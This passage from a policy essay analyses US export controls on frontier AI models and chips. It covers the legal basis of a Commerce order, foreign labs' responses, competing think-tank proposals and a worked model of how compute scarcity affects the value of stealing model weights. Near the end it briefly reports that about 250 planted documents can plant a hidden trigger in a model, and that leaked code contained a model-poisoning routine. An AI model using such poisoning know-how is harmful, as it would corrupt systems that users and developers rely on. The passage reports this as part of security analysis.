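Lutnick relied on two powers. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the department impose interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security, and an export control expert told Reuters that the department had never done so before. A separate regulation lets the bureau require a licence where it sees an unacceptable risk of diversion to military intelligence in certain countries. Lutnick applied this requirement to every foreign person, including Canadians, although the risk came from China and Russia.

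A customer who sends a question to a model also probably doesn't receive an export. The bureau advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export if the user gets neither the technology nor the source code. Mayer Brown notes that Congress is considering a bill to give the bureau power over remote access, which suggests that the bureau doesn't have it yet.

The government's best reply is that customers can distill a model, copying its abilities from its answers, and so receive more than a service. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls this argument weak because of how the rules treat ordinary software. An engineer can, with effort, reconstruct source code from a finished program, yet giving that program to a foreigner in the United States doesn't count as a deemed export. The essay says that access to the weights probably does count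 as a release of technology. Lutnick's legal case was therefore stronger for the few employees who handle weights than for customers.

Members of Congress asked on 18 June whether the department had followed the interagency and public-notice process in the 2018 act, according to a letter from the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026). Kessler told the July hearing that no interagency review had taken place and that none was required. On 23 June a customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order, arguing that it exceeded the government's authority.

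### How foreign developers and customers responded

Foreign developers used the shutdown to promote their own models. The next day, the Chinese lab Z.ai released GLM-5.2, which anyone could download, and promised access without borders. A day later, Rio de Janeiro's city government published a model built on Alibaba's Qwen. The Japanese lab Sakana advertised its Fugu Ultra as having "frontier capability without the risk of export controls". Even Palantir, an American defence contractor, advised customers to consider open-weight models so that they could control their own fate.

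*Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) treats the three releases as responses to the order. The order may well have prompted their timing and marketing, but nobody trains a competitive model that quickly, so at least GLM-5.2 would have existed without it. Figures on customers who left American models and stayed away after 1 July would be better evidence of lasting damage, but Graylin and Rosenwasser give none.

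They also argue that the order locked most of the labs' engineers out of their own models, because up to 70 percent of technical staff at leading labs are foreign-born. This overstates the effect, since many foreign-born engineers are citizens or permanent residents, whom the order didn't cover. Engineers on work visas did lose access to the most capable model they had helped to build, whether or not they were under suspicion.

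### Replacing denial with something else

Graylin and Rosenwasser make the broadest case against denial, arguing that three years of chip restrictions pushed China to build cheaper models and give them away. On OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, Chinese open-weight models rose from less than 2 percent of traffic in late 2024 to about 61 percent of traffic among the top models in 2026. Graylin and Rosenwasser add that Beijing discouraged its labs from buying Nvidia's H200 once Washington allowed it, which a country desperate for chips would not do.

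Like download counts, the OpenRouter figures measure popularity, and they leave out customers who buy directly from American labs. Beijing's reluctance was also only partial, since Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in a single quarter before it stopped shipping. The harder problem is that Chinese labs' progress under the controls does not show that the controls failed unless the labs would have done no better with all the chips they wanted. Feith notes that Chinese AI companies regularly name access to advanced chips as one of their greatest constraints. They are in a good position to know, although companies that trail their rivals also have a reason to blame their chip supply.

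Graylin and Rosenwasser propose replacing denial with openness, making American models available to the whole world, with firmer regulation at home. They point out that China already reviews models before release and had more than 700 on file by the end of 2025. They don't propose making the weights harder to steal.

Jamison (2026), in *Beijing Wants to Lock Down AI. Washington Should Open It Up*, also recommends openness, arguing that blocked customers will go to competitors and stay there. He would still deny advanced capabilities to strategic rivals in some circumstances. Graylin and Rosenwasser think America should be open because China is giving its models away, while Jamison thinks so because Beijing may soon restrict its own. Both recommendations seem to depend more on a belief that wide use brings lasting influence than on Chinese policy.

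*You Can’t Export-Control the Future*, from the International Center for Law & Economics, offers a proposal closer to protection. It compares AI to malware, which is hard to contain and most dangerous where people use it. The centre would concentrate on cloud services, identity checks, monitoring and security controls, much as banks fight fraud, and would encourage open-source tools for defenders. These measures would help against distillers and against people like the Amazon researchers but with worse intentions. However, they mainly protect against misuse of a model in service, so a lab could do all of them well and still lose the weights to a bribed administrator.

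Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues for adding to export controls rather than abandoning them. Smugglers get chips through third countries, and developers find ways to need fewer of them, so Chatham House wants further limits on who may rent computing power, and on what customers may ask a model and at what scale. It reasons that a rival would find it much harder to get around all of these limits than one or two.

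That holds only if the layers have different weaknesses. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Google had supplied AI services to Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent, according to the Atlantic Council's *Country-based AI controls are failing. The spyware industry demonstrates why* (2026). A subsidiary that passes as Singaporean when it buys model access may also do so when it rents chips. Spyware companies have long set up foreign subsidiaries to escape export rules. The Atlantic Council explicitly wants to improve controls rather than end them, and it recommends that sellers find out who really owns each customer and track the people behind restricted companies when they reappear elsewhere.

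| | Main complaint about denial | Proposed instead or in addition | Makes weights harder to steal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graylin and Rosenwasser | It spurs rivals and costs trust | Open access abroad, regulation at home | No |
| Jamison | Blocked customers turn to competitors | Wide sale, with denial for some rivals | No |
| International Center for Law & Economics | Chips matter less over time | Hardening and monitoring models in service | Only incidentally |
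| Chatham House | Chips leak, and labs learn to need fewer | More layers of control | No |
| Atlantic Council | Subsidiaries evade rules based on countries | Ownership checks across the market | No |

None of the five proposes replacing chip controls with the labs' own security. Whether that could work depends on whether the American lead is mostly know-how or mostly chips. Good security could preserve a lead in know-how until rivals worked out the same methods. Security alone can't preserve a lead that is mostly chips, because a rival that can buy the chips can train its own model without stealing anything. By Feith's figures, chips are a large part of the lead. He says the best American chips are about five times as powerful as China's best, and cites an estimate that Huawei may make only one to two percent as much advanced AI computing capacity this year as the United States.

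The costs don't favour replacing export controls with model security either. The Bureau of Industry and Security wants to raise its enforcement budget from $122 million to $301 million, while Nevo estimated that data centres at RAND's highest security level would cost tens of billions of dollars. Export controls have a larger hidden cost in lost chip sales. At $2.4 billion a quarter, Nvidia's licensed sales to China would come to almost $10 billion a year, and would probably be higher without any controls. But chip companies bear that cost, whereas labs or taxpayers would have to pay for the security.

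A government that lifted chip controls now in exchange for better security would also give up an imperfect barrier years before its replacement was ready. Reviewers reportedly put Anthropic and OpenAI at or just below SL3 in December 2026, and the people designing SL5 hope to make it possible by 2028 or 2029.

### One mission

Feith rejects the choice between the two policies. He wants to stop China from getting round U.S. controls by any of five routes: "buy, rent, smuggle, steal, or build". To do this, officials have to refuse licences for the best chips, stop Chinese companies from renting them abroad, and trace smugglers through chains of shell companies instead of stopping at the first name on a shipping form. They also have to guard chipmakers such as TSMC in Taiwan and the Dutch equipment maker ASML against spies, and keep China from getting the machines it needs to make advanced chips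 itself.

"Steal" in this list refers to chip technology, which Feith treats separately from the theft of AI models. This strengthens the argument, because it means chip controls need counterintelligence even if no lab ever loses a model. A spy who took enough of ASML's know-how to China would help it make chips that no export licence covers.

Spies may also be interested in the people who sell the chips. In November, allegations emerged that a suspected Chinese intelligence operative had targeted Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive. *Espionage, AI, and the Risks of Strategic Overreaction* (CSET, 2026) warned against treating the allegations as evidence of a coordinated campaign.

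Several people who share Feith's aim think the government is failing at the easiest of the five jobs. Ben Buchanan, President Biden's former AI adviser, also wants strict chip controls. Dmitri Alperovitch, a cybersecurity entrepreneur, told a House committee that the government should grant no licences to export advanced AI chips to China, "period", and should rely more on civil penalties, which need less proof than a criminal case. The House Select Committee on the CCP found that China lawfully buys large volumes of advanced AI chips, gets round the controls through cloud services, and remains the largest market for chipmaking equipment, none of which requires smuggling.

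Enforcement has been uneven even where the rules are strict. As of July, the bureau had not added a company to its export blacklist since October 2025, the longest gap since 2008, according to a think-tank count cited by S&P Global. It has also struggled to track chips after sale, and America's allies have usually had looser rules, as the American Action Forum points out.

If export control and counterintelligence are one mission, somebody still has to decide how to divide money between them and which tool suits which danger. In June each letter came from one department acting alone, and the order shows the risk of choosing the wrong tool. Lutnick's department took a tool it had used to keep chips from particular Chinese buyers and applied it to a weakness in a model's safeguards, without the review by the State, Defense and Energy departments that an ordinary licence application gets. Engineers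 fixed the weakness with a better filter, which they could have built without cutting off the customers.

Lohn (2026), in *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, thinks Congress should demand assurances that AI companies can protect their technology before granting them any of the energy, water, land, financial backing or regulatory relief they want. That would give the government some influence over labs that could otherwise decline its help. It would also tie support for building computing capacity to the security of what the companies do with it.

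### How scarcity changes the motive to steal

Export controls and model protection can work against each other, because a country that can't buy enough chips to train a frontier model has more reason to get one some other way. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, reports that export controls left China with a large and growing shortage of computing power, and that Chinese developers have tried to make up for it with smuggled chips, foreign data centres and the outputs of American models.

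Withholding the models adds another motive to steal them. Lohn told a congressional commission in April that no one in China could try Anthropic's first Mythos model, so Beijing would "have to steal it" to find out what it could do. Releasing Fable 5 to the public reduced this motive a little, since a foreign intelligence service could study most of the model's abilities by paying for an account, except during 18 days in June. The labs also hold lists of thousands of unfixed software flaws, which make them more tempting targets.

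Lohn nevertheless calls China's incentives "mixed". He thinks Chinese companies are competing mainly to spread good, cheap models widely, so they don't always need the very best. Beijing also fears foreign technology that someone could cut off or tamper with. Researchers have shown that as few as 250 planted documents can give a model a hidden trigger, and code that Anthropic leaked in March included a routine for poisoning models built to copy its product. A government might therefore hesitate to run its ministries on a stolen model, just as Beria distrusted stolen reports about the bomb. It would hesitate less to use one for hacking, because its own experts can check whether the software flaws the model finds are real.

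Ending the chip controls wouldn't stop the spying, which predates them. Lohn recalls the Titan Rain attacks on the U.S. government and defence contractors more than 20 years ago, and the 2009 theft of intellectual property from American technology companies. Linwei Ding began copying Google's files in May 2022, five months before the first broad chip controls.

### A stolen model with many chips and with few

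How much harm a theft does depends on the computing power available to the thief. In an example with invented figures, two states steal the same weights, and each copy of the model needs ten chips to run. The first state has 100,000 spare chips and can run 10,000 copies, while the second has 2,000 and can run 200. Searching one large program for flaws takes one copy 1,000 hours, and copies can share the work perfectly.

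| Task | Total work | State with 100,000 chips | State with 2,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search one program | 1,000 hours | 6 minutes | 5 hours |
| Search 10,000 programs | 10 million hours | 42 days | 5.7 years |

Scarcity hardly protects a single important target, because it delays the poorer state by only a few hours. It protects other targets much better, because software makers could fix most of the 10,000 programs long before that state reached them.

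The gap is even wider for AI research. The experiments a model proposes also need chips, which the poorer state would have to take from those running the model. The poorer state therefore couldn't do much to improve the stolen weights, while the richer state could use them as the starting point for a better model.

The same example shows when scarcity makes theft more attractive. Suppose the richer state could train an equally good model itself in 3 months, and the poorer one would need 24. A rough measure of what a theft is worth is the time it saves multiplied by the number of copies the state puts to use:

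value of the theft = months saved × copies used

If both states want as many copies as they can run, the theft is worth 3 × 10,000 = 30,000 copy-months to the richer state and 24 × 200 = 4,800 to the poorer one, so scarcity has cut its value by more than four-fifths. But if each wants only 100 copies, for a few operations against the most valuable targets, the theft is worth 300 copy-months to the richer state and 2,400 to the poorer one, eight times as much. The two values are equal when the richer state wants 1,600 copies and the poorer one runs its maximum of 200, because 3 × 1,600 = 24 × 200.

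This calculation overstates what the poorer state gains from theft, because a stolen model becomes outdated. If the model is worth having for only the first six months, the poorer state gains at most 6 × 200 = 1,200, and the threshold falls from 1,600 copies to 400. Chip controls still strengthen the motive to steal for a spy agency that needs a few hundred copies, and weaken it for a government that wants to run its economy or its research on a stolen model.

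China, unlike the poorer state in this example, could surely find the 1,000 chips that 100 copies would need. The bureau approved 75,000 advanced chips for Alibaba alone, although approval doesn't guarantee delivery. No plausible tightening of the controls would prevent China from finding enough chips. Export rules also can't control the weights once they have left. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) makes this point about weights that developers publish, and it applies equally to stolen weights.

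Selling China more chips would therefore have opposite effects on the two kinds of theft. It would slightly reduce an intelligence agency's reason to steal a model for a few operations, because Chinese labs would build comparable models sooner. But it would remove the main limit on what China could do with a model it had already stolen.
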